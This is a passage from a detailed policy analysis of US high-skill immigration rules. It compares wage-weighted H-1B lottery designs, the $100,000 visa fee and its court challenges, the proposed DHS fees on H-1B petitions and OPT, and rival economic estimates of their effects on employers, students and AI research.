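He counted as large outsourcers the firms with an outsourcing business that registered more than 2,000 people in any year, such as Infosys, Wipro and Tata. They would have received about 8% more visas under the rule and over 60% fewer under a ranking by pay. The October comment, after some data cleaning, put the gain at 10% and added further options:

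| Way of allotting 85,000 visas | Median salary | Visas to large outsourcers | Visas to foreign students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random lottery | $92,000 | 12,300 | 43,000 |
| Lottery weighted by Wage Level | $95,000 | 13,500 | 40,100 |
| Lottery weighted by pay | $103,000 | 10,300 | 43,200 |
| Lottery weighted by pay, adjusted for region and age | $100,000 | 9,300 | 48,200 |
| Strict ranking by pay | $140,000 | 4,800 | 46,200 |

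Outsourcers gain because they mostly hire mid-career people in occupations with modest pay. In fiscal year 2024, their workers' average Wage Level was 2.24, compared with 1.89 at other companies, but their median salary was $8,000 lower. Students lose out because nearly twice as many of them were at Level 1, even though they earned more than other new H-1B workers.

The certified forms could have distorted this result too, if other companies tend to pay further above the required minimum than outsourcers do. The Economic Innovation Group mostly worked out levels from salaries, as the rule does, and still found that outsourcers would gain 7.4%. But it estimated that median pay would rise by 9%, three times Neufeld's figure, so he probably understates how well the rule picks out higher earners.

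The table also shows that IFP's most striking contrast combines the effects of two changes. Switching from Wage Levels to pay, while keeping a lottery with one to four entries, raises the median salary by $8,000. Removing the lottery raises it by another $37,000.

The weighted lottery looks better for AI research than IFP's title suggests. In Neufeld's own simulation, PhDs receive 22% more visas under the weighted lottery than under the random one, and would receive 148% more if visas were ranked by pay.

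Employers can also game Wage Levels by changing a job title. In San Francisco, a coding job that pays $155,000 is Level 1 if it is classified as software developer and Level 4 if it is classified as computer programmer, and the two occupations are hard to tell apart. A high salary is harder to fake because the employer has to pay it.

### The costs DHS left out

Clemens, Neufeld and Nice (2025) sent DHS a separate comment arguing that it had ignored what the country would lose if fewer foreign students came and stayed. They put the loss at up to $72–145 billion a year after ten years.

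The estimate uses the method from *Brain Freeze*, with a smaller cut. Students would get 7% fewer H-1Bs from cap-subject employers, which means 5.9% fewer moves from student visas to H-1Bs overall. Other students would not come, or would leave without trying for a visa. In a NAFSA survey, about half of the current master's and doctoral students who expected to stay said they would stop trying under such a rule. The estimate therefore assumes a lasting 10% cut in foreign STEM graduates, which would shrink the high-skill STEM workforce by 1.9%.

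The timing problem in *Brain Freeze* also applies here. If the shortfall built up evenly over 20 years, the loss after ten would be closer to $18–36 billion.

The visas that students lose would go to other people. Clemens and colleagues reply that these replacements would be older and lower paid, and that immigrants who came as students file patents at 2.8 times the rate of those who came on work visas. This is a good reason to expect some loss, but Clemens and colleagues don't subtract what the replacements would contribute.

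This October estimate is hard to reconcile with January's *Talent Recruitment Roulette*, in which Neufeld found that the much stricter 2021 ranking by Wage Level would *add* $61 billion a year to GDP compared with the lottery. The January figure covers the earnings of whoever gets the visas and leaves out the students who stay away, while the October figure covers only those students. Neither gives the net effect, which could be positive or negative.

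### Rival proposals

The Economic Innovation Group agrees with IFP about the flaw but prefers a different fix. It would estimate each applicant's earnings up to age 65 from their age and salary offer, adjusted for local prices, and give visas to those with the highest totals first. In its simulation, the median salary rises from $100,000 to $140,000, outsourcers lose 78% of their visas, and students' share of visas rises from 52% to 74%. Ranking applicants by salary alone, adjusted for local prices, raises the median further, to $154,000, but leaves students' share at 51% because it favours people well into their careers.

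The Economic Policy Institute gave the DHS rule qualified support. Its main worry is that employers use H-1Bs to undercut Americans, and Wage Levels are relevant to that because they compare a worker's pay with local pay for the same occupation. An engineer on $110,000 in a city where engineers usually earn $150,000 would do well in a national ranking by pay, even though the employer is paying $40,000 less than usual. IFP's regional adjustment only partly solves this, because it corrects for local prices but not for what the occupation normally pays.

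The Center for Immigration Studies wanted a stricter approach than DHS's, and the 2021 ranking is one example. In Neufeld's January simulation, that ranking cut visas to firms that depend heavily on H-1Bs by 41%. So some of what IFP dislikes about the 2025 rule comes from its mild weights as well as from the Wage Levels. Neufeld had to infer each worker's level from job codes and postcodes in that paper, so the two simulations are not strictly comparable. The drawback of the strict version is that new graduates at Level 1 get no visas.

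### What salaries miss

Ranking by pay has problems of its own. In fiscal year 2024 it would have given no visas to anyone earning less than $130,000.

Start-ups often pay partly in shares, which a salary ranking leaves out. The government could count shares, but nobody knows what they are worth in a company too young to have a valuation. Neufeld notes that start-ups would no longer have to compete with outsourcers for visas, but says that without data on start-up salaries he can't tell whether they would gain overall. They would at least know in advance roughly what salary would secure a visa, which matters a lot to a company with only a few employees.

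Universities are cap-exempt, so most postdocs would be unaffected. The people at risk are researchers at private companies in low-paying fields. A biologist earning $95,000 would lose to a mid-level software engineer, even if the biologist's work were worth far more to everyone else. Neufeld answers that salary is still one of the strongest signals available. That may be true on average, as the PhD figures suggest, but salary would still undervalue researchers like the biologist.

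Cheaper regions are the easiest to protect, because adjusting salaries for local prices would reduce the gain in national GDP by only about $700 million a year. Neufeld would also adjust for age, because a 25-year-old earning $140,000 will probably contribute more over the rest of their career than a 64-year-old earning $150,000.

*Practical H-1B Reforms to Serve U.S. Economic Interests*, from the Washington foreign policy think tank CSIS, suggests a more direct remedy, with separate pools or adjusted weights for entry-level workers and small firms, and priority for struggling regions and for industries such as AI. Reserving visas for AI would serve IFP's purpose better than any general ranking, but officials would have to decide which jobs count as AI, and employers would relabel jobs to fit.

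### The first weighted lottery

DHS kept the one-to-four scheme in its final rule, published on 29 December 2025 (Greenberg Traurig, *USCIS Finalizes Wage Weighted H-1B Cap Selection Rule, Effective Feb. 27, 2026*). Employers registered workers under the new rule in March 2026 for fiscal year 2027 visas.

Employers submitted 211,600 eligible registrations, 38.5% fewer than the year before. According to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, 71.5% of the people selected had US advanced degrees, up from 57%. Only 17.7% of selections were at Level 1, while the Economic Innovation Group's figures imply that roughly a third of earlier applicants were at that level.

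The windfall for outsourcers did not happen. EconoTimes' *H-1B Registrations Fall at Infosys, TCS and Cognizant* (2026) reports that registrations by the largest IT staffing and outsourcing firms fell from 24,946 to 2,055, with Infosys dropping from 8,886 to 759. Neufeld had warned that his simulation held the pool of applicants fixed, but he also thought that outsourcers might avoid the new $100,000 fee by bringing staff in on L visas, which are for transfers within a company, and then switching them to H-1Bs. Few seem to have tried this, given how far registrations fell.

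The fee took effect at almost the same time, so this doesn't show that Wage Levels are a good way to choose people. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *Workers’ H-1B Lottery Wins Boosted Under New Trump Framework* (2026) thought the fee was the main reason for the smaller pool. The fee applied to workers hired from abroad, who had made up four in ten new H-1B employees, so it probably also explains much of the rise in US degrees. In Business Standard's *H-1B costs soar, prompting Indian IT companies to rethink US hiring* (2026), the immigration lawyer Poorvi Chothani attributed part of the drop at Indian firms to the weighting and part to their growing use of AI.

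The choice of method also matters less when the pool is smaller. There were places for 18% of registrations in April 2024 and for 40% in March 2026. Some law firms told Bloomberg Law that well over half of their clients' workers had won places, compared with about a third in earlier years. The lawyer Cyrus Mehta expects that if the fee stays blocked in court, more companies will petition for workers overseas after the March 2027 lottery. The choice of method would then matter more.

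When USCIS announced in July that it had filled the cap, it had not yet published detailed selection rates, according to the National Law Review. IFP had asked DHS to release the salary, occupation and Wage Level behind each registration. Without that data, outsiders can't tell whether employers responded to the rule by paying more or by changing job titles.

### Prevailing wages

Wage Levels were first used to set the legal minimum pay for H-1B workers. An employer must pay at least the prevailing wage for the job's occupation, area and level. In 2026 the Labor Department proposed raising these minimums, which Bloomberg Law reported would add tens of thousands of dollars to the pay employers must offer.

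Higher minimums would also affect the lottery, which uses the same thresholds. A salary that now reaches Level 3 might reach only Level 2, giving the worker one fewer entry. A salary that now just reaches Level 1 would be too low for an H-1B.

IFP's alternative, Experience Benchmarking, would compare a foreign worker's pay with that of equally experienced workers. The present system only approximates this by treating points in an occupation's overall pay range as career stages, although the underlying survey doesn't record workers' experience. If the Level 1 wage rose sharply, a company could have to pay a new foreign graduate more than an American classmate it hired on the same day. Under IFP's approach, the classmate's pay would be the benchmark for the graduate, and an outsourcer employing someone with ten years' experience would have to match what others with that much experience earn.

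That seems a fairer test of whether an employer is undercutting Americans, but it needs reliable pay data by experience for each occupation and area, and small occupations may have too few people to compare. It also wouldn't fix the lottery, because an acupuncturist who earns a lot for an acupuncturist would still rank above an AI researcher on ordinary pay for the field. IFP would therefore need a separate ranking by actual salary.

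The Labor Department's rule was still a proposal in April 2026, after registration for the first weighted lottery had closed, so the old thresholds determined how many entries each worker got.

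## What a $100,000 fee would do

The fee that probably shrank the 2026 lottery pool came from a presidential proclamation. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since proposed two more charges of about the same size, each paid by different people:

| Charge | Amount | Who pays | For which workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proclamation, September 2025 | $100,000 | Any H-1B employer, including universities | New hires from abroad |
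| DHS fee on H-1B petitions, proposed August 2026 | $103,265 | Employers subject to the cap | All 85,000 a year, including graduates already in the country |
| DHS fee on OPT, proposed October 2026 | $70,000, then $30,000 for each further period | The student's college | Foreign students and graduates who use OPT |

The proclamation spared graduates who switched from a student visa inside the country, but not cap-exempt employers. Neufeld pointed out at the time that it covered national laboratories and research universities, according to College Towns' *Impact of $100K H-1B Fee on International Students and US Higher Ed*. The DHS fee on H-1B petitions would instead exempt universities and charge companies the full amount for hiring new graduates.

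### The proclamation in court

The proclamation's stated aim was to make H-1Bs more expensive so that companies would stop using them to replace Americans on a large scale. Officials also accused some employers of using the visa to hold down wages. Experts told PBS News that the reality was more complicated.

In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington upheld the fee, rejecting a challenge from the US Chamber of Commerce. Twenty states won their challenge in Massachusetts, where Judge Leo Sorokin vacated the fee on 8 June 2026, as CBS News reported in *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*. The fee had been in effect for about eight months. On 24 July a federal appeals court refused to let the government resume collecting it during the appeal. The court relied partly on the Supreme Court's decision in the 2026 tariff case, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, which held that a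 broadly worded power to act does not include a power to raise revenue.

IANS's *Second US judge blocks $100,000 H-1B fee* (2026) reports that a California judge also ruled against the fee at the end of September. The agencies had skipped the rulemaking steps that the law requires, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*. DHS can avoid that fault by publishing its newer charges for comment, as it has done. But following the right steps would not give it the power to tax, so the Massachusetts ruling is the greater threat to those charges.

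The proclamation was due to expire on 21 September 2026, and President Trump reportedly renewed it that month. Forum Together's *Recent H1B Actions* (2026) noted in September that the government was not collecting the fee. According to the latest reports, from October and November, the courts are still blocking the fee and both DHS charges are still proposals. Public comment closed on 24 September for the proposed H-1B charge and in early November for the proposed OPT charge.

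### How far demand can fall

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gives a different reason for its own H-1B fee. Its *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) describes the fee as revenue for running the legal immigration system. DHS expects to collect $8.8 billion a year, which is $103,265 for each of 85,000 visas, so employers would have to use every visa to produce that amount.

The fee could discourage sponsorship and still raise revenue, because far more employers want H-1Bs than can get them. DHS expects applications to fall but still fill the cap, the American Institute of Physics reported. One critic, however, told Fortune (2026) that DHS contradicts itself by counting on the revenue while praising the fee for discouraging sponsorship.

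In September 2026, the Institute for Progress published an analysis that works out how much demand the programme could lose before visas went unused:

- Employers submitted 343,981 eligible registrations for fiscal year 2026.
- USCIS had to select about 120,000 of them to end up with 85,000 approved petitions, because not every selection leads to an approval.
- Demand could therefore fall from 343,981 to about 120,000, a drop of 65%, and the cap would still fill.

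That margin is probably too high now. Employers submitted only 211,600 registrations for fiscal year 2027, and a drop of more than 43% from that level would leave visas unused. Some overseas demand will return if the proclamation fee stays blocked, so the real margin probably lies between the two figures.

### The dispute over pay

DHS's confidence comes from *The H-1B Wage Gap, Visa Fees, And Employer Demand* (2026) by George Borjas, a Harvard economist who has also served as a senior economist on the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Borjas found that H-1B workers earn 16% less than comparable Americans, and he uses what employers save on wages to estimate what they would pay for a visa.

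If a job pays an American $120,000 and an H-1B worker 16% less, the employer saves $19,200 a year, or about $115,000 over the six years an H-1B normally lasts, so a $100,000 fee could still be worth paying. If the gap is only 5%, the six-year saving is $36,000 and the typical employer would refuse to pay. Savings vary between employers, so some would pay even if the average gap were small. This example leaves out workers changing jobs, wage growth and differences in productivity, which Borjas's model includes.

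He and Ozimek, of the Economic Innovation Group, found errors in Borjas's data and put the gap at 5%. Clemens made further corrections and found that H-1B workers earn 6% *more* than similar Americans. Borjas then revised his paper, using survey data on American workers for every year from 2021 to 2024. He wrote in *Revised Version of H-1B Wage Gap Paper Available* that the gap had barely changed, to 15.5%.

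His advice on fees changed much more. In February he estimated that a fee of $118,000 to $264,000 would raise the most revenue, with little or no effect on hiring. A later version, *The H-1B Wage Gap, Visa Fees, and Employer Demand* (Borjas 2026), lowered the range to $97,000 to $154,000. Even a fee in that range could leave visas unused, because selling fewer visas at a higher price can sometimes raise more revenue. Daniel Di Martino accepts that the wage gap is real but still thinks $100,000 is too high. He prefers the $97,000 end of the range because it assumes demand like today's, while the top end reflects the hiring boom after the pandemic.

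### Five estimates

IFP ran Borjas's simulation with each of the three pay gaps. It also used USCIS's data on petitions while the proclamation was in force, and its own survey of employers. The table shows the effect of a $100,000 fee that each source implies, using fiscal year 2026 demand as the starting point.

| Source of the estimate | Fall in demand | New H-1Bs issued |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borjas: H-1B workers paid 16% less | 63% | 85,000 |
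| He and Ozimek: paid 5% less | about 70% | 74,000 |
| IFP's survey of employers | 77.5% | 54,000 |
| Clemens: paid 6% more | 78% | 53,000 |
| Response to the proclamation | 91% | 21,000 |

IFP reports He and Ozimek's result as a 13% cut in visas, which works out to demand falling by about 70%. Demand would still fill the cap only under Borjas's estimate, and only narrowly. If demand fell by the same percentages from the smaller 2027 pool, about 30,000 visas would go unused even under his estimate.

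Three of the estimates rely on the same simulation, so they are less independent than they look. Clemens's finding is also hard to reconcile with that simulation. If employers pay H-1B workers more than similar Americans and still compete for visas, they must want something other than cheap labour, so wage savings are a poor guide to what they would pay for a visa. That could make the 78% too high. IFP sees a bias that would make it too low, because its simulation uses Borjas's estimate of how much savings vary between employers. Errors in his data probably inflated that estimate, so the simulation may contain too many employers with large savings.

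The proclamation is the only real test of a fee this size, but it covered only hires from abroad. Employers could avoid it by hiring graduates already in the country, which wouldn't let them avoid the DHS fee, so the 91% should be an overestimate. But few employers seem to have switched. Hires from abroad had been about four in ten new H-1B workers, and total registrations fell by 38.5%, roughly the drop we would see if nearly all the overseas demand disappeared and nothing replaced it. The weighted lottery started at the same time, so this is only a rough check.

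DHS dismisses the fall as a "short term shock". IFP replies that the fall grew from 81% in the first full month to more than 97% in the last. It could also have grown if employers were waiting for a court to strike down the fee.

In the Institute for Progress' *Survey of Companies and Universities on $100K Duty* (2026), employers that use the H-1B programme said what they would do under a hypothetical fee on every new H-1B, including those at cap-exempt employers. The survey's weakness is that these employers had a stake in the answer, since a firm that wants to stop the fee has a reason to predict a large cut. The 77.5% is also the median company's answer, so the total could fall by less if the biggest sponsors made smaller cuts.

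Still, the evidence on DHS's side is weaker. As a check on Borjas, USCIS ran its own regression to see how employers respond to fees, but it used each employer's *total* fees as the price. That total is the fee per petition times the number of petitions, so a company that files 100 petitions pays about 100 times as much as a company that files one, however sensitive either is to price. The regression therefore gives a number close to 1 regardless of how employers respond, and USCIS got 0.94 to 0.97. Its data also covered fee increases of around $920, which are a poor guide to the effect of a $103,265 increase.

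### Would the Treasury gain?

IFP argues that the government would probably lose money on the fee. It estimates that without the fee, workers arriving on new H-1Bs over the next decade would pay $133 billion in federal taxes. If visas fell by 75% and the remaining workers earned $167,000 on average, their taxes and the fee together would bring in only $74 billion.

But a 75% cut is the most extreme of IFP's five results. With the 38% cut that IFP derives from Clemens's pay figures, the fee would raise about $54 billion over the decade and taxes would raise about $82 billion, even if average salaries stayed the same. The total of $137 billion is slightly above the baseline. With a 13% cut, the Treasury would gain nearly $60 billion. IFP's better argument is the wider loss to the economy, which these figures don't include.

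### Fee or tax

The law lets USCIS charge fees "for providing adjudication and naturalization services" and recover the cost of similar services that it provides free to asylum applicants and other immigrants. IFP argues that DHS wants to charge for much more than these services. Deciding an H-1B petition costs about $610, according to USCIS's own cost model. DHS would send about 64% of the new revenue to other agencies, including $2.96 billion a year to the immigration courts and $350 million for Labor Department enforcement such as wage investigations and housing inspections.

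DHS points to a clause that lets the fee account "reimburse any appropriation". IFP replies that the clause covers only money spent on adjudication and naturalization services. When Congress has wanted immigration fees to pay for other agencies, it has written that into law. In 2004, for example, it divided an anti-fraud fee among the State Department, DHS and the Labor Department.

The courts have not settled whether the fee is legal. A court blocked a 2020 DHS rule that tried a narrower version of the idea, because the acting secretary held office unlawfully. IFP's legal argument is stronger than its forecasts, partly because DHS concedes in its notice that the fee isn't tied to "providing a specific service". David Bier of the Cato Institute also considers the fee illegal.

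### Finding the price by auction

IFP doesn't oppose every fee. It concedes that a higher charge "could help prioritize top talent", because employers would pay most for the workers they value most. In that respect, a fee resembles the salary ranking that Neufeld prefers to the lottery.

The dispute over H-1B pay affects whether the fee would select the right people. If Borjas is right that employers value H-1Bs because they save on wages, some of the employers most willing to pay the fee will be those who underpay their workers most. Borjas still expects a fee to make the H-1B workforce more skilled.

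The fee would also favour large AI companies. A laboratory that pays a researcher $280,000 can afford $103,265 far more easily than a start-up that pays partly in shares. Employers would risk losing the money, since DHS doesn't plan to refund the fee if USCIS denies the petition, and the worker can leave for another company.

If DHS insists on a large fee, IFP suggests a descending auction to find the right amount:

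1. USCIS opens registration at $103,265, and employers who register commit to paying it.
2. If too few commit to fill the cap, USCIS announces a lower price and reopens registration. Earlier registrations carry over.
3. USCIS repeats this until it has enough commitments, and everyone it selects pays the final price.

If DHS is right about demand, the cap fills in the first round and the government loses nothing. If DHS is wrong, the price falls until employers want all the visas. This is a good way to handle uncertainty that no study is likely to resolve. But a company that wants thousands of visas could hold back some registrations to lower the price of all the others. IFP believes Congress would have to authorise both the auction and DHS's fixed fee.

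### The fee on OPT

Under the Department of Homeland Security's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), a college would pay $70,000 for a student's initial OPT and $30,000 for each later period. A STEM graduate who used all three years would cost the college $100,000. Shen (2026) writes in the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training* that the total could be higher for someone who also did an internship before graduating. If the H-1B fee also took effect, the college and the employer would together pay $203,265 to keep one such graduate.

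DHS says the fee would combat fraud and protect American workers. It cites an investigation that found more than 10,000 OPT participants at "highly suspect employers", some of which listed home addresses as the workplace of hundreds of students. IFP says these are 3% of participants and argues that DHS could bar such employers instead. DHS also wants to stop companies using OPT to avoid the H-1B fees, and expects colleges to recommend only their most promising students.

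Stopping fraud would not satisfy every critic. The Center for Immigration Studies' *Eliminating Fraud Will Not Fix OPT* objects mainly that OPT has become a large guest-worker programme that Congress never created, with more than 505,000 participants in fiscal year 2024.

DHS assumes foreign enrolment would not change, noting that only about 20% of foreign students used OPT in 2024. That figure includes students years away from graduating. Among foreign graduates, 54% use OPT, as do 64% of those in STEM and 67% of those with PhDs.

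*DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (Institute for Progress, 2026), by Buxton-Walsh, Neufeld, Nice and three colleagues, gives two estimates of the fee's effect. The first, from a recent economics paper, is that OPT participation would fall by 23–99%. The second, from IFP's survey of current and recent foreign students, is that they would be 40–80% less likely to try to stay.

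A range as wide as 23–99% mostly reflects doubt about who would end up paying. Clemens (2026), in *Taxes on High-Skill Immigration*, modelled a $100,000 charge on OPT for bachelor's and master's graduates:

- If students pay, the number starting OPT falls by at least 19%. Clemens gets this minimum from how enrolment responds to tuition. Someone who has already earned the degree has only the right to work left to buy, so the charge should deter at least as many people as an equal rise in tuition would.
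- If employers pay, it falls by between two-fifths and three-quarters.
- If universities pay, it falls by about four-fifths.

DHS would send the bill to colleges, which points to the largest fall. But dozens of colleges have told DHS that they can't afford it, and that passing it on to students would create a "pay-to-play" system, as Alonso (2026), in *Colleges Say OPT Fee Would Cost Tens of Millions*, reported. If colleges did pass it on, the fall could be much smaller. (Clemens thanks Neufeld and Nice for their help, so his paper isn't entirely separate from IFP's work.)

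IFP estimates that after ten years the fee would cost the economy $362 billion a year and leave the high-skill STEM workforce 6.3% smaller. Both numbers are very close to those in *Brain Freeze*, and the same doubt about timing probably applies. If the shortfall built up evenly over 20 years, it would average a quarter of its full size over the first ten, and the cost would be nearer $90 billion a year. IFP also expects 46,000 fewer Americans to enrol in bachelor's and master's programmes each year, because foreign students' tuition helps pay for American students' places.

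For AI, this fee could matter more than either H-1B charge because it applies earlier in the immigration process. According to Clemens, 82% of foreign STEM graduates who stay to work on OPT or an H-1B start with OPT. Similarly, City Journal reports that most immigrant founders of top AI companies came on student visas.

People with doctorates are central to IFP's argument about AI, but Clemens leaves them out because universities often fund their studies and they have more visa options. A college that has paid for someone's PhD has little tuition income from that student to put toward another $70,000. The most accomplished graduates could try for an O-1A, and universities could still hire others on cap-exempt H-1Bs. The fee would most hurt people who want to join or start a small AI company before they have the record an O-1A requires.
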